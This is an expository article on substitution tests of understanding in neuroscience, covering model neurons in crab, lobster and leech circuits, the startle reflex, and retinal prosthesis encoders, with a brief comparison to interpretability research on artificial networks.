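# Replacing neural circuits with models as a test of mechanistic understanding

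## Reading a circuit, predicting it and replacing it

A substitution test measures how well someone understands a neural circuit. The tester builds a model of the circuit, replaces the circuit with it, and checks whether the rest of the system behaves as before. Neuroscientists have run versions of the test on single neurons in crabs and lobsters, and on the retina, the cerebellum and the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models work internally, do something similar when they replace part of an artificial network with hand-written code or a simpler trained network.

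In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) offered the idea behind the test as one possible definition of understanding, by which scientists understand a brain region once they can describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between so exactly that a synthetic part could do the region's job. This standard is attractive because a diagram or a plausible story cannot meet it, but it is much less clear whether a working substitute amounts to understanding.

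### Neurons, biological and artificial

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. That signal is usually a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the cell's output fibre. A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information is in their timing and number. The fibre meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike typically releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out some function. Scientists decide where to draw a circuit's boundaries, and they could often have drawn them elsewhere.

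An artificial neuron keeps this outline but almost none of the biology. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, which that function leaves unchanged. Engineers arrange artificial neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which play roughly the part of synaptic strengths. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the study of brains with the study of AI models, describe the circuits in such networks as features (meaningful internal representations, such as an edge detector in a vision model) joined by weights. The largest models have hundreds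 of billions of adjustable numbers. An experimenter with the model's files can read all of them and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

### Three things to do with a startle circuit

A sudden loud noise makes a mammal flinch, and the circuit responsible is short enough to trace from end to end. *Origin and function of short-latency inputs to the neural substrates* (Gómez-Nieto, Horta-Júnior and colleagues, 2014) describes three groups of neurons connected in sequence in the rat. Fibres from the inner ear excite the cochlear root neurons, which spike about 2.2 milliseconds after the sound begins. These excite giant neurons in a brainstem area called the caudal pontine reticular nucleus, or PnC, which spike at about 5.2 milliseconds. The PnC neurons excite motor neurons, and the muscles respond at 6 to 10 milliseconds.

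Decoding this circuit means recovering the stimulus from the recorded activity. (In other circuits the target might be a memory or a concept, and a decoder trained on an artificial network is called a probe.) Gómez-Nieto and colleagues recorded from the PnC on one side of the brain. The neurons spiked more when the sound reached the opposite ear than when it reached the near one, and most when it reached both. With enough such recordings, a decoder could infer from the spikes alone which ear had heard the sound. It succeeds if it guesses well above chance on trials not used to fit it. Success shows that the spikes contain the information, but not whether the motor neurons use it.

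Prediction runs the other way: given the sound, state what the circuit will put out, whether that is spikes in the PnC or the size of the flinch. A crude model might give no flinch below 80 decibels and a steadily larger one above. Gómez-Nieto, Hormigo and López (2020), in *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment*, review several effects that would defeat it. The flinch shrinks when the noise repeats, which is habituation. It grows in the presence of a light or tone that the animal has come to associate with a shock. And it shrinks, or vanishes, if a weak sound, flash or touch comes just before the loud noise. Researchers measure this last effect, prepulse inhibition, as a percentage:

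inhibition = 100 − 100 × (flinch with the weak stimulus first ÷ flinch to the noise alone)

If the noise alone produces a flinch of 50 units and the noise after a faint click produces one of 20, the inhibition is 60%. In laboratory animals the effect appears when the gap between click and noise is roughly 20 to 500 milliseconds. The crude model would give 0%, because it responds only to the current loudness and has no memory of sounds even half a second earlier. Yet it might do very well if it were tested only on single bursts of noise in a quiet box. A predictive model succeeds if it is accurate on new inputs, and how much that success means depends on how varied those inputs were.

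Replacing a circuit requires even more than predicting it. An experimenter might silence a rat's PnC and wire in a chip that receives spikes from the cochlear root neurons and stimulates the motor neurons. To preserve the reflex's timing, the chip would have to respond in about 3 milliseconds, the interval between the spikes at 2.2 and those at 5.2 milliseconds. To succeed, it would have to make the rat flinch with the right muscles, at the right moment and by the right amount. The rat should also flinch less at the fiftieth noise than at the first, less when a faint click precedes the noise, and less with one ear plugged, as the rats of Gómez-Nieto and colleagues did. A microphone that triggered a shock to the legs would also make a rat jump, but it would fail all these tests.

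Replacing a circuit also introduces feedback that offline prediction lacks, so a good offline score does not settle how well the replacement will work. When experimenters score predictions offline, every trial starts from a real recording, so an error on one trial does not affect the next. Once the model replaces the circuit, its output affects what the animal does, which affects the input the model receives a moment later, and small errors can build up. But the rest of the system may compensate for errors that look serious offline.

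### Models of what a circuit does, and of how

The chip could contain either an input-output model or a mechanistic model. An input-output model is a formula or trained network fitted to recordings until it reproduces the circuit's outputs from its inputs. It isn't meant to show how the circuit produces those outputs. A mechanistic model has simulated cells and synapses that are meant to correspond to the real ones in the circuit.

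Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, regard retinal and cochlear implants as attempts at input-output replacement. They argue that such a black box may be enough to capture what a circuit computes, but not how it does so. Many neuroscientists follow the vision scientist David Marr in asking three questions about a system: what problem it solves, by what steps, and in what physical material. Marr and his colleagues give the example of a cash register, which adds numbers by some procedure, such as summing the rightmost digits first and carrying to the next column, and carries out that procedure with gears or silicon. An input-output model of the register would get the totals right without revealing the procedure or the material.

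Mechanistic and input-output models differ in how they handle changes inside the circuit. A mechanistic model of the startle circuit should predict what happens when a drug weakens one set of synapses, because it has a counterpart for those synapses, which an input-output model lacks. Gurushankar and Grover base a stricter standard on this difference. They propose that someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit must be able to name a minimal set of internal changes that would give it some other desired behaviour. Replacing the whole circuit with a better one might well not count. They also prove that no general procedure can meet this standard for every possible system.

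The oldest way to probe the inside of a circuit is ablation, removing or silencing a component to see what changes. In *A Brainstem reticulotegmental neural ensemble drives acoustic startle reflexes*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2021) ablated the reticulotegmental nucleus, a small nucleus next to the PnC, in mice. They killed its neurons in some mice with an enzyme that triggers cell death and temporarily silenced them in others with a drug. Either way, the mice flinched less at loud noises, while their coordination and response to pain stayed normal. The nucleus gets its own direct input from the first auditory station in the brain, and its neurons spike about 5.1 milliseconds after the noise, almost exactly when PnC neurons do in the rat. So, at least in mice, the chain of three stations leaves out a second route.

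Ablation is good at revealing how a circuit is wired, but much weaker at showing what a component contributes. Jonas and Kording showed this on the 6502 microprocessor of early home computers, whose workings nobody disputes. In a simulation of the chip, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of a smaller group stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happens to depend on an operation that another does not. From the ablation results alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

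### "If you can't make one"

Building a system might teach us more about how it works than taking it apart. The physicist Richard Feynman left the best-known statement of this idea on his last blackboard at Caltech before his death in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, it has become the favourite quotation of synthetic biologists, who build new biological systems from genetic parts.

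The philosopher Fred Dretske defended nearly the same claim in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske, 2000), an essay first published in 1994. He believed the title but admitted he couldn't state it in a form that was strictly true. It has obvious exceptions, since a person may know how a thing works and still lack the materials, money or strength to build it, or the law may forbid it. The claim therefore has to be about an inability that comes from ignorance.

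Even with that repair, the conditional makes the ability to build something necessary, but not sufficient, for knowing how it works. Dretske expressly denied suggesting that it was sufficient. His son had once put together a television from a kit by following the manual and learned nothing about how television works. In a discussion of brain implants, whose value as evidence philosophers dispute, Chirimuuta (2013) likewise says in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain* that practical mastery may be necessary for theoretical insight but is certainly not sufficient.

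Taken alone, Dretske's conditional makes a failed substitution more informative than a successful one. If a team cannot make a working startle chip, and the cause is not coarse electrodes or slow hardware (the laboratory equivalents of having no money), then the team does not know how the circuit works. If the chip does work, the conditional does not show whether the engineers understand the circuit or have fitted a large network to a large set of recordings, which is somewhat like following the manual.

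The 6502 is a purer example than the television. Hobbyists photographed the chip, traced its transistors and connections, and produced a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator is about as good a substitute for the chip as there could be. Yet when Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience analyses to all of its output, they did not arrive at the account any computer engineering student could give, with its registers, adders and instruction decoder. Artificial networks are an extreme case, because copying them perfectly takes no effort. Gurushankar and Grover cite Gao and Ganguli's argument that researchers can simulate these networks completely and would still readily agree that they do not understand them. Replacing part of a network with an exact copy would pass any substitution test without showing that anyone understood that part. A substitute's success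 is good evidence of understanding only if the substitute is simpler than the original or easier for a person to follow.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without the aerial, another would find radios that play without it, and the two would argue until someone noticed a switch that accounted for the difference. This approach would fix some radios, because replacing a part that looks burnt with a new one of the same kind will probably work, even if the repairers don't know what the part does. It would fail on a radio whose components are all intact but badly tuned, because tuning doesn't show in how the parts look or how they are connected.

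An engineer could fix that radio too, and Lazebnik attributed the difference between engineers and biologists to language. Engineers share an exact, quantitative notation that lets anyone with the training calculate what a device will do, while biologists had arrow diagrams that supported few definite predictions. So he objected more to biologists' failure to describe things in a form anyone could build from than to their failure to build them. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied that biologists can now rewrite an organism's genome, as a programmer might hack a phone, without any deep understanding of its complexity. If he is right, this helps plant breeders, but it also makes successful intervention weaker evidence of understanding.

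### Five questions to ask of any substitution

How much a successful substitution shows, then, depends on the details of the experiment. Five of them matter in almost every case.

1. What did the experimenters replace? It might be one cell, one station of a circuit or a whole region. If a station merely relays its input, a length of wire could stand in for it, and the success of a sophisticated model there would not mean much.

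2. What kind of model did they put in? An input-output model can at best show that they have captured what the circuit does. A mechanistic model, or a rule that a person can read, at least makes a claim about how.

3. Was the original really out of action? A chip in place of a mouse's PnC could get the credit for flinches that the neighbouring nucleus was driving. Silencing is often partial, and brains are plastic, so other regions can take over from a damaged one.

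4. Did the substitute compute live? A device that plays back a stored burst of stimulation whenever a noise occurs would produce a flinch. It would produce the same flinch whatever the cochlear root neurons were sending, so it would be a trigger and a recording rather than a model of the circuit.

5. What did they measure? "The rat flinched" is a weak result. The size and timing of the flinch across repeated noises, faint clicks and plugged ears would be a strong one, particularly beside results from the intact animal, from the animal with the PnC silenced and no chip, and from an animal whose chip delivered the same amount of stimulation at random.

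## Model neurons wired into crab, lobster and leech circuits

Since the early 1990s, researchers have wired model neurons into living circuits in crabs, lobsters and leeches. These animals suit the work because a whole circuit may have only a dozen or so cells, and a researcher can find the same cell in one animal after another. In these hybrid circuits, living neurons exchange signals in real time with simulated or electronic ones. Most depend on a technique called the dynamic clamp.

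### How the dynamic clamp works

The inside of a resting neuron is electrically negative relative to the outside, usually by some tens of millivolts. This voltage, V, changes when ions (charged atoms) cross the cell's membrane through channels. Two quantities determine the current through a given type of channel. The conductance, g, measures how easily ions get through, and the reversal potential, E, is the voltage at which the net flow stops. The current is

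I = g(V − E)

The dynamic clamp uses this formula to make a cell behave as if it had channels or synapses that it lacks. A computer connected to an electrode in the cell repeats four steps:

1. It measures V.

2. It works out g. For a simple leak, g is constant. For a channel that opens and closes with voltage, g comes from equations describing how the channel responds. For a synapse, g depends on the voltage of the sending cell, which can be living or simulated.

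3. It computes I.

4. It passes that current through the electrode and starts again.

If the artificial channel has a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and a reversal potential of −80 millivolts, the clamp draws 0.3 nanoamps out of a cell at −50 millivolts, pulling its voltage down, but only 0.1 nanoamps at −70 millivolts. The current through a real channel also varies with the cell's voltage, whereas a fixed injected current does not. Prinz, Abbott and Marder (2004), in *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, gave update rates of 2,000 to 50,000 cycles a second for the systems then in use.

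Their review includes a small substitution test on two types of potassium channel in a neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia*. When this neuron spikes repeatedly, its spikes get wider, and drugs that block the two channel types abolish the widening. With the drugs still present, the experimenters used the clamp to add computed versions of both conductances, and the widening came back. The test is unusually complete because it showed both that blocking the original channels had a visible effect and that the model reversed it.

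The clamp reproduces only part of what a channel does. Its current enters at the tip of the electrode, normally in the cell body, so it can only approximate channels far out on the cell's branches. The clamp also supplies the charge that calcium channels would carry but not the calcium itself, which has its own chemical effects inside the cell. The electrodes also limit the scale of the work. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* points out that such hybrids can include only one or a few living neurons.

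### Substitutes in the lobster's stomach circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. About fifteen of them form the pyloric circuit, which drives a pump that moves shredded food out of the stomach. The circuit is a central pattern generator, meaning it produces a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, joined by electrical junctions, set the pace. They fire a burst of spikes together, then the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires, then the pyloric (PY) neurons, and the cycle starts again. The chemical synapses among these cells are all inhibitory, so each group suppresses others while it fires.

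Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, built a model LP neuron from measurements in crabs and connected it to a lobster's PD neuron, with an inhibitory synapse in each direction. The computer updated the model every 0.7 milliseconds. The model had six conductances, including one for the h-current, which switches on when a cell's voltage falls and pushes the voltage back up. The researchers adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the rhythm as the lobster's own LP neuron, which was still firing in the circuit. The model was therefore an additional LP neuron rather than a replacement, and the match in timing shows only that they could tune such a model to fit.

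Strengthening the model's h-current was more informative. The model then fired more spikes per burst, which inhibited the PD neuron for longer and slowed the whole cycle. It also began firing later than the living LP neuron. These effects arose from the interaction between the model and the lobster circuit, and no recording of the intact circuit could have shown them.

When the model was connected to an AB and a PY neuron, the voltage dips that its spikes caused in both living cells grew larger during each burst. In the PY neuron, this was presumably because the cell's voltage was rising away from the synapse's reversal potential, which increases V − E. The AB neuron's voltage was falling, and the same model synapse probably caused larger dips there because the cell's own channels were closing, which left the synapse with more influence.

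According to Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, the group that built the model LP neuron went on to replace an LP, a PD or a PY neuron with a more detailed model, and many features of the rhythm survived. Pinto and colleagues themselves wanted to know how much of that detail was necessary. Their analysis of recordings from isolated lobster neurons suggested that three to five variables were enough to describe the voltage swings. They therefore used equations of a type introduced by Hindmarsh and Rose, which in the simpler, three-variable version are

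dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(S(x + k) − z)

Here x stands for the voltage, y for a fast current, z for a slow one and I for the input. The other letters are constants, and μ is only about 0.002, which makes z slow. While the neuron spikes, z builds up and lowers x until the burst ends. Then z decays and another burst can begin. The equations contain no sodium, potassium or calcium channels. They run on a simple analogue circuit, and an adjustable amplifier reshapes its output to resemble that of the cell under study.

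Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, replaced the AB neuron with a three-variable electronic neuron, which they coupled to a pair of PD neurons isolated from the rest of the circuit. The characteristic rhythm returned. This is better evidence than the first LP experiment, because the living AB neuron was no longer there to produce the rhythm. The result is also somewhat surprising, because neurons like these can burst irregularly when alone, and the regular rhythm comes from the coupling.

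*Topology of Central Pattern Generators*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, cites the substitution as some evidence for the "realistic structure" of Hindmarsh-Rose neurons. The experiment does support this if "structure" refers to the interplay of fast and slow variables, but it cannot support a claim about ion channels, because the model has none. Pinto and colleagues are more careful, holding that how complicated a model neuron needs to be depends on the function one wants to represent.

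### Two electronic neurons for the leech

A leech has a ganglion of about 400 neurons in each segment of its midbody. In each ganglion, a sensory neuron called the P cell responds to pressure on the skin and excites another neuron, the AP cell. In *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003) describe a device they built to stand in for the P cell. One part produces a pulse whenever its input crosses a threshold. The other is an artificial synapse, which models the build-up and loss of the chemical transmitter and computes a current to inject into the AP cell.

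In each of ten experiments, the researchers first made the living P cell fire with a train of brief pulses and recorded the AP cell's response. Then they stimulated the device instead. By adjusting the strength of the synapse and the rate of transmitter loss, they could get the same number of AP spikes at the same times. Because they had tuned the device to produce this match, changing the AP cell's resting voltage was a fairer test. When they did this, the responses to the P cell and to the device changed in similar ways.

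The task was easy, though, because the P cell only had to turn each pulse into a spike and pass it on, and the device did not have to respond to anything the AP cell did. Aliaga and colleagues conclude that their simplifications are satisfactory at the scale where the number and timing of spikes matter, which seems about right for what they measured.

In *Using a hybrid neural system to reveal regulation of neuronal network activity*, Sorensen, Cymbalyuk and Calabrese (2004) put a substitute neuron through a harder test, in the circuit that times the leech's heartbeat. In this circuit, pairs of neurons called heart interneurons inhibit each other and burst alternately. This is a half-centre oscillator, an idea that goes back to the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown. The researchers connected one living heart interneuron to one silicon neuron through artificial inhibitory synapses, and the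 pair alternated much as two living heart interneurons do. The silicon neuron had to respond to its partner on every cycle, since the rhythm depends on both.

They then varied the h-current on each side by changing a setting in the silicon neuron and using the dynamic clamp to add artificial h-current to the living one. The changes had closely matching effects in the two neurons. In both, the amount and speed of the h-current determined how long the neuron stayed silent under inhibition before it recovered and burst again. The length of this silence determined the period of the rhythm and, when the two sides differed, each side's share of the cycle. This finding about the living neuron would have been hard to get with a drug, which cannot increase a single current by a chosen amount on one side only.

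The effect of the h-current depends on both the cell and the circuit. In the leech pair, more h-current makes an inhibited neuron resume firing sooner, which tends to speed up the rhythm. In the lobster, strengthening it in the model LP neuron slowed the rhythm, because the LP neuron fired for longer and inhibited the cells that set the pace. Predicting both results therefore requires knowing how the neurons are connected as well as how the current works.

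### Predicting a rhythm before connecting the cells

Hybrid circuits can also test predictions about circuits that do not exist yet. Given one living neuron and one model neuron, each bursting at its own pace, will the two lock into a shared rhythm when connected? To answer this in advance, researchers measure a phase resetting curve, which records how much an input shifts a neuron's next burst depending on when in the cycle it arrives. Oprisan (2012), in *Bifurcation structure of phase locked modes in Type I excitable cells*, defines it as

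F(φ) = (T₁ − Tᵢ) ÷ Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the neuron's normal period, T₁ is the length of the disturbed cycle, and φ is the fraction of the normal period that has passed when the input arrives. If a neuron bursts once a second and inhibition half a second into the cycle delays the next burst by 0.2 seconds, then F(0.5) = 0.2.

The experimenters measure the living neuron's curve in isolation, using the dynamic clamp to deliver the input it would receive from its future partner, and do the same for the model. They can then calculate the pair's rhythm from the two curves. Suppose that both neurons have a normal period of 1 second and that F(φ) = 0.4φ, so inhibition causes a longer delay the later it comes. A neuron inhibited t seconds into its cycle will burst again 1 + 0.4t seconds after its previous burst, which is 1 − 0.6t seconds after the inhibition. If the neurons are to alternate steadily, each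 must wait as long after being inhibited as the other does, so t = 1 − 0.6t and t = 0.625. They should therefore burst exactly half a cycle apart, with a shared period of 1.25 seconds, longer than either neuron's normal period.

The pattern must also be stable. If one burst comes 0.1 seconds late, the next neuron's response is off by 0.06 seconds and the one after that by 0.036. Each error is 0.6 times the previous one, so the errors die away and the neurons should stay locked. If a different curve made this factor larger than 1, errors would grow and the pattern would break up.

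*Phase resetting and phase locking in hybrid circuits* (Oprisan, Prinz and Canavier, 2004) tested the method on 164 hybrid networks, each with one living and one model neuron connected by inhibitory synapses whose strengths varied across networks. The predictions about one-to-one locking were right for 161. In the other three, which had very weak coupling, the method predicted locking that did not occur. The predicted timings were generally accurate to within about 10%, roughly the amount by which the living neuron's own period and phase resetting curve varied. Some predictions were right only when they also included the input's effect on the second burst after it arrived.

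The method did worse with excitatory synapses, getting 64 of 86 networks right. Some failures occurred because the coupling lasted so long that it was effectively continuous, which breaks the assumption that inputs arrive as separate pulses. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* (Thounaojam and colleagues, 2014) traces gradual and sudden changes in the timing of hybrid pairs to slow drift in the living neuron's period. One pattern it describes is phase slipping, in which the faster neuron repeatedly gains a full cycle on the slower one.

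These predictions are a stronger result than a match obtained by tuning the model, because the curves came from isolated neurons, while the predictions were about how the neurons would behave together. But a phase resetting curve describes only a neuron's input-output behavior, so two neurons with very different channels could have the same curve.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

Neurons and circuits with different insides can in fact behave almost identically. Biologists call this degeneracy, and the best-known demonstration of it concerns the pyloric circuit. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three model cells, one for the AB and PD neurons together, one for LP and one for the PY neurons. They had five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, which differed in their conductances. Seven synapses connected the cells. The four that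 did not end on the PY cell could take any of five strengths, and the three that did could take any of six. Every combination gives

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of these produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a much stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the range found in the animals. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and the strength of most synapses ranged across them from zero to the maximum tested. Two of these circuits had nearly indistinguishable rhythms even though every conductance the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

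Almost 98% of the circuits failed, so degeneracy does not mean that any circuit will work. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. We can therefore infer something about that synapse from the rhythm, but much less about most of the others.

Simulations might overstate how much living neurons can vary, so experiments are also needed. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) used the dynamic clamp to couple crab neurons to the same model neuron, and varied the strengths of the synapses and of an added h-current. The crab neurons' electrical properties differed severalfold, even within a cell type, but the hybrid circuits could produce similar rhythms when those two strengths were suitable.

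Intact circuits vary too. The currents in a crab's LP neuron differ substantially from one animal to another, but the neuron fires at much the same point in the cycle. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found no linear relationship between the shape of the LP neuron's synaptic input and its voltage-gated currents. Such a relationship might be expected if each animal's synapses compensated for its particular channels.

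When an electronic neuron restores the pyloric rhythm, its behaviour is sufficient for the job, but the result does not identify the conductances of the neuron it replaced. Many different sets of conductances can produce the same behaviour, and the animal may use a different set from the model. There may be no single correct set of values for the LP neuron, since conductances vary among healthy crabs, so a substitute could reproduce the circuit's function in every animal without matching the conductances of any of them.

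Disturbing the circuit can narrow the range of plausible models. Prinz, Bucher and Marder suggest that fewer of their model circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemical modulators that alter the rhythm in the living animal. Morozova and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, give an experimental reason to expect this. They built half-centre oscillators from pairs of crab neurons that alternated in one of two ways. In "escape" circuits, the inhibited neuron recovers by itself and silences its partner. In "release" circuits, the active neuron's inhibition weakens first, which allows its partner to fire. The release circuits tolerated changes in their synaptic and h-current conductances but were easily disrupted by warming. The escape circuits tolerated warming but needed those two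 conductances to be closely matched. Normal activity may not reveal which mechanism a circuit uses, so a substitute that alternates correctly at one temperature could still work by the wrong mechanism.

Work from 2026 has not removed this limit. *Blue plaque review series*, a 2026 review of Graham Brown's ideas, credits the dynamic-clamp experiments with showing how right he was about what drives half-centres, but this concerns the principle, not any animal's conductances. In *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, Reyes, Huerta and colleagues (2026) return to recordings from 11 spiny lobsters in which the dynamic clamp weakened, cancelled or reversed the effect of the synapse from the LP neuron to a PD neuron. They altered a connection rather than replacing a cell, but the same manipulation would make a demanding test for a model LP neuron, which would have to match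 the living one with the synapse both intact and altered.

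## Encoders that stand in for the retina

An electronic neuron in a lobster replaces one cell, but a retinal prosthesis has to take over part of a much larger circuit. In *The Neuronal Organization of the Retina*, Masland (2012) counts more than 60 types of neuron in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Common diseases such as macular degeneration kill the photoreceptors, the cells that turn light into electrical signals, but leave many of the neurons behind them alive. Engineers can stimulate these surviving neurons, but how well the patient then sees depends partly on whether anything still does the processing that normally happens between the photoreceptors and the stimulated cells.

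### From photoreceptors to ganglion cells

Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, and bipolar cells pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells link neighbouring photoreceptors, and amacrine cells link neighbouring bipolar and ganglion cells. Masland describes three stages of processing. The first splits the photoreceptors' output into about 12 parallel streams, and the second connects these streams to particular types of ganglion cell. The third combines bipolar and amacrine activity into roughly 20 encodings of the scene, which go to the brain.

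Some ganglion cells, called ON cells, fire more when their patch of the scene brightens, while OFF cells fire more when it darkens. Many ganglion cells also compare the centre of their patch with its surroundings. Suppose a cell takes the brightness at the centre and subtracts half the brightness on each side. Under uniform light of 10 units, the result is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, so the cell doesn't respond. If there is an edge and the brightness on one side drops to 2, the result is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, so the cell responds.

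Early implants did none of this. Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath, then at Weill Cornell Medical College, describe the problem in a patent, Cornell University's *Retina prosthesis*. Existing devices simply turned the brightness at each point into a proportional rate of pulses, so they would have sent the same signal in both of the cases above. Their electrodes were also 10 to 100 times the size of a retinal cell. An electrode that large drives ON and OFF cells together, which amounts to reporting that the same spot has become both brighter and darker. Patients could see spots and edges, and at best could make out letters about 7 degrees across, equivalent to 20/1400 vision. (The usual threshold for legal blindness is 20/200.)

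### A model of each ganglion cell

Most efforts to improve these devices went into packing in more and smaller stimulators. Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012), in *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision*, argued that it matters just as much to drive the stimulators with the retina's own code. They built an encoder, a set of input-output models with one for each ganglion cell. Each is a linear-nonlinear model, which computes the cell's firing rate λ at time t as

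λ(t) = N((X ∗ L)(t))

X is the incoming film. L is a filter, a set of positive and negative weights over space and recent time, and ∗ means taking the weighted sum of the film at each moment. N is a function that converts this sum into a firing rate, which cannot be negative.

In the mouse encoders, L covered a grid of 10 by 10 pixels and 18 time steps of 67 milliseconds, so the model's output depended on the last 1.2 seconds of film. A separate weight for every pixel at every step would require 1,800 numbers per cell, too many to fit reliably. The researchers therefore treated L as one spatial pattern multiplied by one time course. The pattern took 100 numbers and the time course 10, for a total of 110 per cell.

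In the last stage, the encoder turns the firing rate into spikes. It divides time into steps of 0.67 milliseconds, and the chance of a spike in each step is the firing rate times the length of the step. At 60 spikes a second, the chance is 60 × 0.00067, or about 0.04. For each step, the encoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and produces a spike if the number is below that chance.

To fit L and N, the researchers recorded from healthy mouse retinas while showing them random flicker and a film shot in New York's Central Park. They then looked for the filter and curve that made the recorded spikes most probable. For spikes generated in this way, that means maximising

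Z = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

where the tᵢ are the times of the recorded spikes. The first term rewards a model for giving a high rate when the cell did spike, and the second penalises it for giving high rates all the time.

Fitting the models to films of both natural scenes and random flicker was important because models fitted to one kind of stimulus had tended to fail on others. Natural scenes consist mostly of coarse, slow changes, while random flicker has more fine, fast ones. According to Cornell University's patent, the parameters fitted to both also worked for stimuli in neither set, such as moving stripes.

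The researchers tested the models against 515 real cells on new stimuli, and the model cells carried nearly as much information about the stimuli as the real cells did. The encoders also predicted a difference between ON and OFF cells that was not obvious in advance. In dim light, ON cells should be better at distinguishing slow movements and OFF cells at distinguishing fast ones, and in daylight this difference should disappear. Recordings from real retinas matched this prediction.

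### Driving a blind retina

Nirenberg and Pandarinath made the substitution with optogenetics, which uses light-sensitive proteins to control neurons with light. They used mice whose photoreceptors degenerate and whose ganglion cells carry one such protein, channelrhodopsin-2, from green algae. Each spike from the encoder triggered a brief flash that made the corresponding ganglion cell fire. In the comparison condition, the mice had the same blindness and protein, but the light followed the raw image. This is a good control because only the encoder was missing. In tests with films, the researchers also matched the control's highest pulse rate to the encoder's peak, so weak stimulation is unlikely to explain the difference.

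Most of the tests used retinas removed from the animal. With the encoder, blind retinas shown natural films produced spike patterns that closely matched those of normal retinas, as Retina Today's *Researchers Decipher the Retina's Neural Code to Create Novel Prosthetic Device* also reported. Without the encoder, the cells fired, but not in the normal patterns.

Two further tests put numbers on the match. In the first, a decoder fitted to normal retinas had to work out from the responses of 20 cells which of 15 stimuli had been on the screen. In the second, the researchers searched for the image most likely to have caused a set of responses to a picture of a baby's face, and correlated it with the original. They moved the picture across the retina to collect enough responses, 9,800 of them in the 2012 paper. The patent gives these results:

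| Source of the spikes | Stimuli identified | Correlation with the original face |
|---|---|---|
| Normal retina | 80% | not given |
| Encoder alone | 79% | 0.90 |
| Blind retina driven by the encoder | 64% | 0.76 |
| Blind retina driven by the raw image | 7% | 0.16 |

Random guessing would identify about 7% of the stimuli. The second and third rows separate the effect of the model from that of the hardware. The encoder alone was almost as good as a retina, and most of the loss came from delivering its spikes through the protein, which has trouble following rapid bursts.

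The 7% score came from a decoder trained only on the normal code, so it shows how well a brain that expected normal signals, and never adjusted, could interpret the raw stimulation. A decoder trained on the abnormal patterns might have done better, and so might a mouse with a few weeks of practice.

The test in living animals was simpler. When stripes drift past a sighted mouse, its eyes follow them. Blind mice did not track the raw stripes, but they did track the encoder's output. This reflex depends on ON cells alone, so the mice could pass with only part of the retina's output working. NewYork-Presbyterian's *An Artificial Retina with the Capacity to Restore Normal Vision* (2012) announced the work under a title that goes well beyond this result. The evidence for near-normal vision comes from measuring how much information the spikes contained, and tracking stripes is much simpler than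 recognising a face. Nirenberg later founded a company, Bionic Sight, to develop the approach for patients, according to Drug Discovery News' *Bionic eyes treatments for blindness target the retina and the brain*.

### What the encoder leaves out

Nothing in the equation for λ corresponds to a horizontal, bipolar or amacrine cell. The filter may have negative weights around its edge, which have the same effect as sideways inhibition in a real retina. But the fitted weights would be the same whether horizontal or amacrine cells supplied that inhibition, so we cannot tell from the encoder which did. The patent calls an encoder an "input/output model" and points out that someone could train an artificial neural network on the encoder's output and use that instead. The network would work equally well as a prosthesis, though its internal steps would be entirely different.

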